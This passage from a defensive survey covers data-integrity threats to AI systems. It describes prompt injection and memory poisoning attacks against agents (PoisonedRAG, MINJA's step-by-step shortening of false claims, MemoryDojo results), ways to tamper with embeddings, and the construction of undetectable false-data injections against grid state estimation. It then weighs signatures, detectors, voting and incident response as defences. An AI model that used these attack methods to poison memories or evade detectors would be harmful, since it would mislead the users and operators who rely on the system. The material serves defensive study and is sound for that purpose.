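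A defender can protect each prompt, chunk and note with a message authentication code. When the application stores a record, a separate service computes the code from the record's text, number, owner and version, using a secret key that it keeps outside the database. The system checks the code at every read and drops any record that fails. Because the code covers the number and owner, the check also fails if an intruder copies valid text into another record, for example to give one user's notes to another.

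*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) tested such codes on an agent that answered 15 questions about company policy. The simulated attacker wrote false policies directly into the agent's memory. Without protection, the agent gave the attacker's answer in 93–100% of cases. A filter that looked for suspicious words and statistical oddities lowered this range only to 87–100%, while the codes lowered it to zero.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a similar check and treats its zero result as a property of the design, not a measurement of the model. Sharma's result also follows from the design, because a record without a valid code never reaches the model. Testing is more useful for finding ways text can reach the model without passing the check.

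The protection these codes give also depends on who can request them. A command sent straight to the database, as in the Lilli case, bypasses the service that holds the key, so it gets no valid code. But an intruder who takes over the application itself could ask that service for valid codes. Because system prompts change rarely, a company can sign them on another machine and give the application only the public key. This doesn't suit memory notes, which change all the time and which the running application has to be able to add.

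Replacing the secret key invalidates every existing code, and Sharma accepts losing the old notes. An operator could instead check each record with the old key and give it a new code before retiring that key.

### What the check costs

CodeWall counted 3.68 million document chunks in Lilli's knowledge base. If each is 2 kilobytes, they total about 7.4 gigabytes, and hashing them at 2 gigabytes a second takes about 4 seconds. Reading them will probably take longer. A database that delivers 50,000 records a second would need 74 seconds.

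To answer a question, the system needs to check only the chunks it fetched. Five chunks total 10 kilobytes, which take 5 microseconds to hash, plus a small fixed overhead for each record. No user would notice this delay, so the system can run the check inline. A periodic check of the whole store is still useful because it can reveal an intrusion before a question retrieves an altered chunk.

### Deleted and outdated records

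If an intruder deletes a chunk, every remaining chunk still has a valid code. Suppose the company lowered its hotel limit in May and an intruder deletes the new policy. The assistant may then retrieve the old policy from March, which passes the check. To detect the deletion, the operator needs a manifest of the records that should be in the store.

An intruder can also restore an old record along with its old code, just as with an old manifest, so the checker has to know which version is current. For Lilli's 3.68 million chunks, a list of record numbers and current versions, at 12 bytes per entry, would take 44 megabytes, small enough to keep in memory on another machine. The system could check records against this list inline to reject outdated versions, and periodically to find missing records.

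A Merkle tree needs even less trusted storage, since only its 32-byte root has to be kept where the intruder can't change it. Checking a chunk then requires 22 helper hashes, or 704 bytes, and every legitimate edit changes the root.

Sharma's tests don't cover these attacks, because the simulated attacker could add records but not change or delete them. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) signs every memory note and enters its hash in a log that allows only additions. A legitimate deletion adds a marker to the log, so a missing note without a marker is suspicious. *MemMark* (2026) builds a Merkle tree for each session and stores each record with the hashes needed to check it, so an investigator can still verify the surviving records after someone damages or removes others.

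### Tampering with the index

An intruder can also hide a chunk by changing its embedding. Real embeddings often contain around a thousand numbers, but two are enough to show the problem. Suppose the question has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and the chunk on hotel limits has (0.8, 0.6). To measure their similarity, the system multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results:

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96.

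The maximum is 1, so the system will probably fetch this chunk. If an intruder changes the chunk's second number to −0.6, the similarity drops to 0 and the system fetches something else. The chunk's text is intact and its code is still valid.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) proposes signing each embedding together with the hash of its source text, the time and the author. If each embedding had 1,024 numbers of 4 bytes, Lilli's embeddings would take up about 15 gigabytes, and checking them all would add 7.5 seconds. A false document can have a correctly signed embedding, so these signatures would not eliminate the poisoning of document stores, although the paper presents them as a way to do so.

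Signed embeddings also don't protect the search itself. To save time, large stores usually follow links between similar embeddings instead of comparing the question with every one. An intruder who cuts the links to a chunk makes it hard to find, even though the chunk and its embedding are intact. Rebuilding the links from verified records would repair the damage. Between rebuilds, an operator can run test questions every few minutes and check that the expected chunks come back, but this covers only the chunks those questions should return.

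### Why correctly signed text can still mislead

*The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* describes prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model reads, as a failure of input integrity. Nobody has altered the text, so its integrity-check code is valid, but the system treats a stranger's text as a command.

Databases once had much the same problem. They now prevent it reliably by letting a program send a command separately from the values a user typed, so the database will not run those values as commands.

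*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) explains that a language model receives its instructions, documents and tool results as one sequence of tokens, with no built-in boundary between commands and data. Developers can mark a passage as untrusted, but the marking is only more text, which the model may not follow. The model also can't reliably identify which source a statement came from once several are mixed together.

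Agent memory makes this worse because a single mistake can last. Dash and colleagues give the example of a web page with an instruction to remember that the user prefers to skip two-factor login. If the agent saves this as a preference, it uses its normal procedure, so the note gets a valid code. In later sessions, the agent reads the note as its own knowledge.

Some harmful texts contain no instruction to the model. In another of their examples, a network guide states that staff should re-enter their passwords on the attacker's site. The agent stores this as an ordinary fact about the company, and nothing in the wording distinguishes it from a real policy.

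### Poisoned documents

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) showed that a few false documents can change a model's answer to a question the attacker has chosen. A planted passage works only if the search selects it and the target model bases its answer on it. The researchers began each passage with the question itself so that the search would select it, then had a language model write about 30 words supporting the false answer so that the target model would repeat it. The false claim in one passage was that Tim Cook had left Apple to run OpenAI.

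They planted five such passages for each of 100 questions and used PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, to answer them. The model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions with a store of 2.7 million texts, 99% with 5.2 million and 91% with 8.8 million. As with poisoned training data, a larger collection gave little protection. GPT-4 gave the attacker's answer to 92% to 97% of the questions.

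In *PoisonedRAG*, the system fetched five passages per question and the attacker had planted five, so the model often received only planted passages. Even a careful reader would have struggled to find the right answer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports better results than earlier attacks with only one planted text per question.

### Poisoned memory

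AgentPoison, which Chen, Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, plants records in an agent's memory that the search selects when a request contains a trigger. Sharma puts its success rate at about 62% with one poisoned record among 23,000. But the attacker must both write directly to the memory and get the trigger into the request. An authentication code on each record would stop the direct writes, so this attack is closer to tampering than to poisoning.

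Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, removed both requirements. Their attack, MINJA, works through ordinary requests to an agent whose users share one memory. For example, the attacker asks about a patient and adds a false claim that the patient's data is now under another number. The agent saves its reasoning as an example to use in later requests. Over several requests, the attacker shortens the claim until the saved example looks like a normal question with a wrong chain of reasoning. When someone else asks about that patient, the agent retrieves the example and looks up the wrong patient.

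The tests used agents for medical records, online shopping and general questions, running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. In these tests, 98.2% of the attempts put a harmful record into memory, and the agents then followed the false reasoning in 76.8% of the victims' requests. The memories were small, however, with only 30 to 50 harmless requests mixed in. When the number of harmless requests rose from 25 to 100, the success rate on one medical dataset fell from 69% to 31%. The rate barely changed for the shopping agent and stayed above 80% on a second medical dataset.

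*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) argues that earlier attacks assume too much access. The attacker must either use a user's credentials to reach the memory or the agent, or get the agent to store the same text hundreds of times. This objection is fair for a personal assistant with its own memory, but weaker for a company-wide assistant with a shared memory, where any employee already has the access that MINJA needs.

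*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested a weaker attacker on a current model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The attacker could add text to just one tool result, such as an email the agent read, and had no further contact with the agent. The agent then went on to other tasks, using one of five memory systems. The table shows the share of these later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

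| Memory system | Original poisoned text | Optimized text | Memory filled beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

For the second column, another model rewrote the text repeatedly, using feedback from trial runs on the same memory system. For the third, the researchers first gave the memory about 50 harmless conversations, so the poisoned note had more competition in the search. Those runs also mixed tasks from different fields, which accounts for part of the drop. With Memora, the agent obeyed in only 5.3% of tasks, but it obeyed at least once in 45% of the runs.

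Four of the five systems stored nearly all the poisoned texts, so the systems differed mainly in what happened after storage. Graphiti stored almost all of them but retrieved the poison for only about a third of later tasks, because its search returns short facts that can omit it.

An agent's exposure to memory poisoning also depends on how freely it uses its memory. Dash and colleagues compared two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, that both ran on GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw stored 34% of the poisoned texts, and 17% of the stored texts affected a later session. Hermes stored 67%, and 65% of those texts affected a later session. Hermes loads its notes into the system prompt at the start of each session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when it decides to.

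Less evidence comes from real use. Dash and colleagues refer to incidents involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, but don't separate demonstrations by security researchers from attacks on users. Yang and colleagues cite a February 2026 warning from Microsoft's security team about people who manipulate AI memory for profit. Neither paper estimates how many users such attacks have reached.

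### Labeling the source

A system can label every text with its source and limit what each source may influence. An email can then inform an answer but not authorize a payment. The labels have to cover everything the model reads. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* warns that signing only memory records still lets an attacker send the same text as a false tool result.

Labels easily get lost when an agent summarizes what it has read. The summary carries a valid signature as the agent's own work, even if its content came from an attacker's web page. Ouyang and Hou record which earlier texts influenced each new note, and a note inherits the untrusted label if an outside text influenced it strongly enough. The agent may still read the note, but a separate program blocks sensitive actions that depend on it.

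Signatures alone stopped one of three simulated kinds of memory attack, while signatures with inherited labels stopped all three. In six banking tests on an agent the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable, the attack succeeded every time without the labels and never with them. The researchers report an added delay of less than a millisecond per operation. Using a second language model to judge which texts influenced a note would presumably take much longer.

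The weak point is estimating influence. In one of Ouyang and Hou's models, the estimate starts at 0.9 for the first summary and falls by 30% with each later one, reaching 0.22 by the fifth. With a threshold of 0.3, the system would drop the untrusted label at the fifth summary. A lower threshold keeps the label longer but also labels more harmless notes as untrusted. Ouyang and Hou left the problem of attackers who probe for the threshold to future work.

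The tests showed no loss of usefulness, but real work may be harder. An agent that pays invoices must act on details from outside emails, and a strict rule would block all those payments. The design can replace a suspicious detail with one from a trusted source, such as an account number from the company's supplier list, but this doesn't help with a new supplier.

Records of origin also help operators clean up after an attack. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes a memory record that lists its signer, the user request that led to it and the tool that supplied its content. An operator who finds a compromised session can then isolate every note that came from it. Deleting the original poisoned note is often not enough, because an agent that follows it may write new notes about what it did. In A-MEM, 63% of the later tasks that fetched the optimized poison fetched copies or rewritten versions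 of it.

### Agreement among several documents

If one document is false and most are sound, a system can reduce the false one's influence by answering several times from random selections of documents and taking a vote. Sharma's version fetches 20 memory notes and has the model answer five times, each time from five notes drawn at random. A judge model then groups the answers by meaning, and the system uses the answer from the largest group.

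With one poisoned note among the 20, a random five include it with probability 0.25. In the worst case, the model believes the note whenever it sees it. The attacker then wins if at least three of the five selections include it, which has the probability

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104.

Sharma measured 8.0% over 450 trials, a little under this limit. But the limit rises to 40% with two poisoned notes and 68% with three. With five, the number Zou and colleagues planted for each question, the same formula gives 95%. Counting each source only once would help if the attacker can't pose as several sources.

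In a small store with ten sound notes and one poisoned note, the attack succeeded in 37.8% of trials. Sharma also tried an attack in which the agent itself wrote the poisoned note after ordinary requests, as in MINJA. Against this attack, the codes and the vote together reduced the success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%.

The vote has to group answers by meaning instead of exact wording. In one small test, the attacker won 93% of the time when only identical answers were counted together, and 13% when the judge grouped the same answers by meaning. The false answers all contained the same figure, while the honest ones were different wordings of "I don't know", so exact matching split their votes.

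Correct information can also lose the vote. If only one of the 20 notes contains the right answer, that answer has at most the same 10.4% chance of winning. A newly corrected policy may appear in only one note. Sharma found that accuracy on harmless questions fell only modestly, from 90% to 85%, but the test used a store of ten notes, where each note appears in the selections more often. The test questions also had known right and wrong answers to judge by, which a working system doesn't have.

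Voting takes five model runs per question, plus the judge's work. If the runs happen at the same time, the user waits for about one answer and one judgment, but the operator pays for all of them.

Sharma compared this with another approach, in which the model answers once with its memory and once without, and the system uses the answer without memory if the two disagree. The attack succeeded in 3.8% of trials, slightly fewer than with voting. But the test questions were about a made-up company the model couldn't know about, so correct notes would probably have caused disagreement too, and the system would have ignored the new information that memory is meant to provide.

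### Detectors on retrieved text

Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors on texts meant to poison an agent's memory, then retrained or adapted three of them to detect such texts.

| Detector | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Detection rate after adapting | False alarm rate after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% | 47.7% | 5.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% | not tested | not tested |
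| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% | 61.0% | 8.7% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% | 61.6% | 2.7% |

PromptArmor, which uses a model with 70 billion parameters, did best. It caught 84% of poisoned texts that contained a recognizable command or similar pattern, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or past experience. If one text in 10,000 were poisoned, only about one in 150 of its alarms would be real.

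Dong and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked GPT-4o to flag MINJA's requests. Given an instruction that described the attack on the medical agents, GPT-4o flagged 261 of the 270 harmful requests aimed at those agents, but none of the 225 aimed at the other agents. When told more generally to flag anything risky, it caught 82 of those 225, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests on one medical dataset.

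These detectors were tested against attacks that were not designed to evade them. Zou and colleagues found that neither paraphrasing nor a test for unnatural wording gave enough protection against their planted documents. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that its attack on agent memory also works against both defenses. When Sharma wrote false policies to pass the word and statistics filter, every one succeeded.

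Sharma also offers a proof that no filter can guarantee protection if it looks only at the question and the content of a record. The proof assumes that an attacker can always write a fluent false text that passes the filter, which is nearly the conclusion itself. Still, it makes clear why analysing the wording more closely isn't enough. "Up to €250" and "up to €2,500" are equally natural, and only a reliable source can show which is true.

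A language-model detector is slow. If it needs half a second per chunk, checking five chunks in parallel delays an answer by half a second. The operator can spare users this delay by checking each chunk when it enters the store. At that speed, checking Lilli's 3.68 million chunks would take 21 days on one copy of the detector, or about five hours on 100 copies. The system can then sign each chunk that passes, so that later reads need only the microsecond check. An agent still has to wait for the detector when it reads a web page or email for the first time.

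### Approval before writing to memory

A system can also check a note before storing it permanently. Dash and colleagues recommend narrow rules about what an agent may store, instead of the usual instruction to save anything important. The gap between their two agents suggests narrow rules help. OpenClaw, which stores less, saved 8% of the false facts that looked like ordinary knowledge, compared with 65% for Hermes. But the agents differ in other ways, and the researchers did not compare looser and stricter rules on the same agent.

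Mem0 offers a rough measure of how well automatic selection works under attack, because it uses a language model to extract the facts worth keeping from each session. In *MemoryDojo*, it kept 61% of the original poisoned texts, while the other systems kept at least 98%. After the attacker optimized the text, Mem0 kept 77%. Yang and colleagues don't report how many useful facts it discarded.

Asking a person to approve each record before an agent saves it works only if that person is not the attacker. The shopping agent that Dong and colleagues attacked saved a record only if the user was satisfied with the result. The attacker was the user who gave that approval, so their attack, MINJA, succeeded in 77% of the victims' requests with GPT-4 and 99% with GPT-4o.

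An independent reviewer would be slower and more expensive. If an assistant like Lilli saved one note for each of its 500,000 monthly prompts, and a reviewer spent ten seconds on each, the work would take about 1,400 hours a month. At that speed, a reviewer would probably also accept a well-written false policy. Human review is better reserved for notes that come from outside sources and could affect payments, passwords or other users. Until someone approves such a note, the system can restrict it to the session that produced it, so the agent can finish its task without carrying the note into later sessions.

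## False sensor readings and logs

A reviewer can't check a live measurement against an original, as they could check a memory note against the company's actual policy, because nobody knew the correct value before the sensor reported it. AI systems that help run power grids, water plants and vehicles therefore have to judge each reading as it arrives. Security software has much the same problem with the logs it reads.

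In industry, these systems are part of operational technology, the computers and instruments that control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) describes typical uses. It was published by the US agency CISA, its Australian counterpart ASD's ACSC and partner agencies. Some local controllers run small models that spot anomalies or balance loads, while other models predict when a machine will need repair.

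A signature on a reading shows which device sent it, but not whether the reading is true. An intruder who takes over a meter can make it sign any number, and someone can hold a flame to a thermometer to raise its reading without breaking into the device. The operator has to compare a reading with other information to judge whether it is true.

### The consistency test

Operators of power grids compare their meters with one another in a procedure called state estimation. The grid's state, *x*, is a list of quantities that the operator wants to know, such as voltage angles. The meter readings, *z*, depend on the state:

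*z* = *Hx* + *e*

The matrix *H* describes how each reading follows from the state, and *e* is the small measurement errors. There are usually more meters than unknowns, so software finds the estimate *x̂* that best fits all the readings, giving accurate meters more weight. It then computes the leftover error, *z* − *Hx̂*, and raises an alarm if this is too large.

Suppose two equally good gauges measure the same pressure, which is really 10. If they read 10 and 14, the best estimate is 12, and the readings differ from it by −2 and 2. The squares of these differences add up to 8. If each gauge's normal error has a standard deviation of 1 and the operator accepts a false alarm rate of 1%, the limit for this sum is 6.63, so the test raises an alarm.

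The alarm doesn't show the operator which gauge is wrong. With a third gauge, the readings might be 10, 10 and 14. The average is 11.33, and 14 is furthest from it, so the software can discard that reading and repeat the check. But if an attacker has raised two of the three readings, they are 10, 14 and 14. The average is now 12.67, and 10 is furthest from it, so the software discards the only correct reading.

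If there are two gauges and an attacker raises both readings from 10 to 14, the alarm does not go off. The estimate becomes 14, which matches both readings, so the leftover error is zero.

### False data that fits

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that this blind spot exists however many meters there are. If an attacker picks any change *c* to the state and adds *Hc* to the readings, the estimate moves from *x̂* to *x̂* + *c*. The leftover error becomes

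(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*,

which is exactly what it was before. If the original readings passed the test, the false ones pass too, whatever the threshold.

A small pipe network shows what such a change looks like. Pipes A and B join, and a third meter measures the combined flow.

| Meter | True reading | Attacker changes only A | Attacker changes A and the combined flow |
|---|---|---|---|
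| Pipe A | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Pipe B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Combined flow | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| Do A and B add up? | Yes | No | Yes |

An attacker who controls any two of these three meters can make some undetectable change. For example, one who can't reach the combined meter can raise A by 3 and lower B by 3. In general, with *m* meters and *n* unknowns, controlling any *m* − *n* + 1 meters is enough.

In a large grid, an attacker often needs to control far fewer meters, because each meter's reading depends on only a few nearby quantities. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in a longer version of the paper, simulated a standard test grid with 1,122 meters. In most cases, the attacker needed to control only 10 of them to shift one chosen quantity by a chosen amount.

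The attacker needs two kinds of access. The first is knowledge of *H*, which requires knowing how the grid is connected and the electrical properties of its lines. This information changes with maintenance and breakdowns, and normally only the control center has the current version. The second is the ability to alter readings, either at the meters or before the estimation software uses them. Liu and colleagues consider both hard to get because control centers and substations are guarded. However, someone who has broken into the control center's computers might get both without going near a meter.

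The proof also assumes a simplified, linear model of the grid. This model is less accurate for large grids, so a false change calculated from it may have less effect there. *Vulnerabilities of Smart Grid State Estimation against False Data Injection Attack* (2014) points out that some early defenses rely on the same simplification.

Even an attacker who controls too few meters can do some harm, because the test has to tolerate normal errors. In the two-gauge example, an attacker who controls one gauge can raise its reading from 10 to 13.6 without triggering an alarm, which moves the estimate by 1.8.

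Keeping some meters out of the attacker's reach helps the test catch false readings. In the pipe network, if any two meters are protected, the attacker can change only one, and the test will catch that change unless it is small enough to look like normal error. Running the test more often would not help, because readings that fit *H* will fit it every time.

Cars combine sensors in a similar way, for instance by comparing a satellite position with the turning of the wheels. A sudden jump of 20 meters would stand out, but a slow drift might not. Suppose the car tolerates a mismatch of up to 20 centimeters each second and then adopts the new position. An attacker who shifts the satellite position by 10 centimeters a second could move the car's estimate by 3.5 meters, about the width of a lane, in 35 seconds. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source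 Anomaly Detectors* (2026) cites research on false satellite signals sent to cars that combine several sensors, and on physical attacks meant to fool a car's camera and laser scanner together.

### Detectors that learn normal behavior

False readings that agree with one another may still change over time in a way the real plant never would. Many researchers therefore train detectors on records of normal operation to flag whatever looks different.

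The most popular test data come from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working plant in Singapore with 51 sensors and actuators (devices such as pumps and valves). The data cover seven days of normal operation and four days of attacks, with readings taken every second. WADI, a dataset from the university that runs the plant, covers water distribution.

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 detectors on SWaT. When trained on clean data, the detectors missed between 14% and 42% of the attack data. The one that missed the least compares each reading with its nearest neighbors in the training set. Its scores imply a false alarm rate of about 1.5%, or roughly 21 minutes of false alarms a day.

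*Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Kreso, Tarif and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built on the same idea as the consistency test. A model of the plant predicts each set of readings, and the detector checks how large the prediction errors over the last 60 time steps are on average and whether they vary together in an unusual way. The researchers set its threshold to give a false alarm rate of 1% on attack-free data. The table compares it with two neural detectors. The time to alarm is for one slow attack on SWaT, in which the attacker manipulated water levels for more than eight minutes.

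| Detector | Detection rate, SWaT | Detection rate, WADI | Time to alarm | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAD | 73.1% | 45.0% | 112.5 s | 18.4 ms |
| TranAD | 77.2% | 50.1% | 88.0 s | 75.3 ms |
| Kreso and colleagues | 76.6% | 50.5% | 43.5 s | 0.12 ms |

The new detector needs about 1/600 as much computing as TranAD but raises the alarm only twice as fast. Nearly all of the delay comes from waiting for the readings to become abnormal enough to trigger the alarm, so a faster processor would hardly shorten it. A delay of 43.5 seconds may be acceptable for a tank that takes hours to fill, but a car traveling at 30 meters a second would cover 1.3 kilometers in that time.

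Kreso and colleagues write that the early alarm prevents physical damage, but they tested the detector on recordings, so they could not check whether it does.

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security in Water Systems* (Homaei, Tarif and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper co-written by two members of the same team, presents another detector, with an F1-score of 0.944 on SWaT and 0.902 on WADI. The F1-score combines precision and detection rate into one number with a maximum of 1. The newer detector scored 0.832 on SWaT and 0.615 on WADI. The newer paper calls its WADI score the best of all the methods it evaluated, but those methods didn't include the earlier detector.

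### Faults in the test data

A single event lasting almost 35,000 time steps, or nearly ten hours, makes up around 65% of the attack data in SWaT, according to *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024). A detector that caught only this event would still detect about 65% of the attack data. The survey also lists uncertain labels and an unrealistically large proportion of attack data among the flaws that SWaT and WADI share with other popular datasets.

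Some researchers make the problem worse by using a scoring rule called point adjustment, which counts a whole attack as detected if the detector flags any moment of it. A program that raised an alarm at random in 0.1% of time steps would almost certainly flag the ten-hour event at least once and get credit for all of it. *Position* (2024), a paper on the state of the field, shows that random predictions can score well under this rule. It also recommends that researchers stop using SWaT as a benchmark, though it bases this partly on a private message from another researcher. *PhaseNet++* (2026), which presents a newer detector, still uses SWaT but reports its results without point adjustment.

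### Real plants and attackers who adapt

Good results on a simulator may not carry over to a working plant. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on recordings from a real facility that circulates hot liquid sodium. He fixed the false alarm rate at 0.1%. He added the same kinds of false data to both, such as slow sensor drift or replayed readings, and kept the changes within each instrument's permitted range so that a simple alarm for extreme values would not go off.

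On the simulator, the older statistical detectors caught every attack of six of the seven kinds. On the real plant, detection rates fell unevenly, and neural detectors did worst. Detectors that ranked high on the simulator also tended to rank high on the plant. A simulator can therefore help an operator choose a detector, but the operator has to measure the detector's detection and false alarm rates on the plant itself.

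Blakely's simulated attacker did not know which detector was in use. *Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026) tested adaptive attackers against neural detectors on a small industrial system that mixes liquids. Detection rates fell by 17% to 28% when the attacker knew nothing about the detector, by 29% to 69% with partial knowledge, and by up to 99.95% with full knowledge. Operators therefore have a reason to keep a detector's details secret, but relying on secrecy alone would be unwise.

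Hiding an attack from one detector may leave it visible to another. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) simulated an attacker who disturbs a plant and alters the sensor readings to conceal the disturbance. One detector raised an alarm soon after the attack began, while a common older method took much longer and barely crossed its threshold. Neither gave a false alarm, but the researchers had set both thresholds just above the highest value in their attack-free runs, so this result is weak evidence of how the detectors would perform on other days.

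### Altered and deleted logs

Security software monitors networks mainly through logs. Suppose a model checks for signs of password guessing and the log shows 200 failed logins followed by a successful one. If the intruder deletes the 200 failures, the model receives a record of only one ordinary login. Hugging Face could not have reconstructed the July intrusion from its logs if the agents had erased them.

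False records in the training data can also make a detector less accurate. Ozbek and colleagues added attack data to the records of normal operation used for training, as could happen if someone tampered with a plant's archive or mislabeled part of it. The added data equaled only 1% of the clean training data, or about 46 minutes in a 77-hour training set at SWaT's rate of one reading per second. The best detector's F1-score fell from 0.88 to 0.44.

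Simpler detectors held up much better. Four of them never lost more than 0.07, even when the researchers added ten times as much attack data. But they were less accurate to begin with, and the steadiest of the four missed 42% of attack data even when trained on clean data. Adding random noise to normal records did little harm to any detector at the one noise level tested. The researchers kept the data for setting thresholds clean, but an attacker with access to the archive might corrupt that data too.

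### Append-only logs

An append-only log, which allows additions but no changes or deletions, can use a chain of hashes, as the signed records of training data do. A processor that hashes 500 megabytes a second would spend about 2% of its time hashing 10,000 one-kilobyte entries every second.

A hash chain alone does not reveal entries deleted from its end. If an intruder deletes the last 20 of 1,000 entries, the remaining 980 still form a valid chain. The machine should therefore send each entry to a separate log server immediately after writing it. The intruder can then remove only entries that have not yet reached the server. The machine should also send the server a short message every few seconds, and the server should treat a missing message as a warning.

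A machine that can't send its logs out immediately, for example because its connection is unreliable, can protect older entries with a key that keeps changing. The machine uses the key to compute an authentication code for each entry, then replaces the key with its own hash and erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in at entry 1,000 finds only the current key and can't compute the earlier keys needed to forge codes for earlier entries. The operator keeps the first key somewhere else and can recompute all the later ones to check the log.

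Neither method ensures that the entries are true. Once intruders control a machine, they can make it log harmless activity that never happened, and each false entry will have a valid code. An operator can compare the machine's log with another, such as that of the network equipment it connects to. If the machine's log shows no outgoing traffic but the network equipment recorded 40 gigabytes, one of the logs is wrong. This consistency test has the same weakness as the one in power grids, because an intruder who controls both sources can make them agree.

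An attacker can also get text into a log without breaking in. Web servers record the address of every page that visitors request, even if the page doesn't exist, and an attacker can put instructions in that address. The log entry is accurate, but a language model that reads it may follow the instructions. Append-only storage preserves that entry like any other, so the model's permissions have to limit the damage.

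### What the joint principles ask for

The principles from CISA and ASD's ACSC, which the two agencies published in December 2025 with partners in the US and five other countries, deal with AI in operational technology as a whole. Several of them bear on false readings and logs:

- Operators should log the inputs and outputs of every AI component, with times, and record the AI's actions under an identity of its own.
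- They should know a safe range for each process and keep a known good state that they can restore from backup.
- They should train staff to check the AI's output against other sensors, such as vibration or voltage readings, and against what they can see and hear for themselves.
- They should limit the AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved.
- They should set thresholds at which the plant stops relying on AI, and have a way to return to traditional automation or manual control.

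The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants. They also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system, so the AI has no permanent connection into the plant that an intruder could use.

Involving a person takes time, and the agencies warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Staff who rarely run a plant by hand may also forget how, so under the principles, operators should maintain those skills.

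Manual control also depends on accurate measurements. If an attacker has made a full tank look half empty, a traditional controller will keep filling it just as the AI did, and so will a person reading the same screen. The fallback therefore needs at least one measurement that doesn't pass through the compromised system, even if it is only a glass gauge on the side of the tank that someone has to go and read.

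## What an automatic system should do when a check fails

Detecting corrupted data prevents harm only if a person or a program acts on the result, and at Hugging Face nobody acted in time. Software can respond within seconds, but it will also respond to false alarms, and an attacker may set off alarms on purpose to shut a system down.

### From the alarm to the repair

Suppose an intruder changes the system prompt of an assistant like McKinsey's Lilli, and the prompt fails its hash check when the next question arrives. The response has six steps:

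1. Block the item. The software refuses to send the altered prompt to the model.
2. Isolate the component. The software stops further changes to the database the prompt came from.
3. Switch to a trusted copy. The assistant loads the last signed prompt from another machine.
4. Preserve the evidence. The software saves the altered prompt, the database logs and the recent conversations.
5. Find out what was affected. Investigators work out when the change happened, what else the intruder altered and which answers depended on it.
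6. Restore. The operator closes the hole, repairs the remaining data and lifts the isolation.

Software can carry out the first four steps on its own if someone has written the rules in advance. It can help with the fifth by searching logs and comparing hashes, but a person has to judge how much harm the change did. Software can also restore one signed prompt automatically, but a person should decide when to retrain a model or declare an incident over.

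Isolating an account can disable the application that uses it. In the Lilli case, the agent's commands probably ran under the application's own database account. Disabling that account would have shut the assistant down, whereas removing only the account's write permission would have let the assistant keep answering. Isolation has to come before restoration, because an intruder who still has access can change the prompt again a second later.

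If someone has altered weights or code in GPU memory, restarting the server erases the only copy of that evidence. Saving 40 gigabytes of GPU memory first, to a disk that writes 2 gigabytes a second, takes 20 seconds, and the server can stop answering questions during that time. The copy is less reliable if the intruder controls the software that makes it.

An AI incident also requires unusual records. *Defending AI Systems*, from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends logging prompts, the model's activity, its use of tools and changes to its memory. Microsoft points out that a model may give different answers to the same prompt, so investigators can't count on reproducing a harmful one. A useful log therefore includes the exact text the model received, the model's version and, if possible, the random seed.

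Much of this preparation can go into a playbook, a written plan for one type of incident. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2026) contains sample playbooks for poisoned training data and prompt injection, among others. *Incident Response*, an online reading list, adds MINJA-type memory injection, poisoned document stores and stolen credentials. The playbooks follow CACAO, a standard that lets software read a plan and run some of its steps. Teams need to practice using a playbook to find out how fast they can carry it out.

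Official guidance on AI is less specific about what to do when a check fails. NSA and its partners list incident response planning in a table but don't describe the steps. NIST took comments until January 30, 2026 on a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which covers securing AI systems, using AI for defense and resisting attacks that use AI.

### When to stop the system

Blocking one document costs little, but stopping a whole service can cost more than the attack. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *L* the loss that stopping would avert if it is, and *C* the cost of stopping for nothing. Leaving the system running has an expected loss of *pL*, and stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. The operator should therefore stop when

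*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Dividing both sides by *pC* gives *L*/*C* > (1 − *p*)/*p*. The right-hand side is the number of false alarms for every real one, which an operator can estimate from past alarms.

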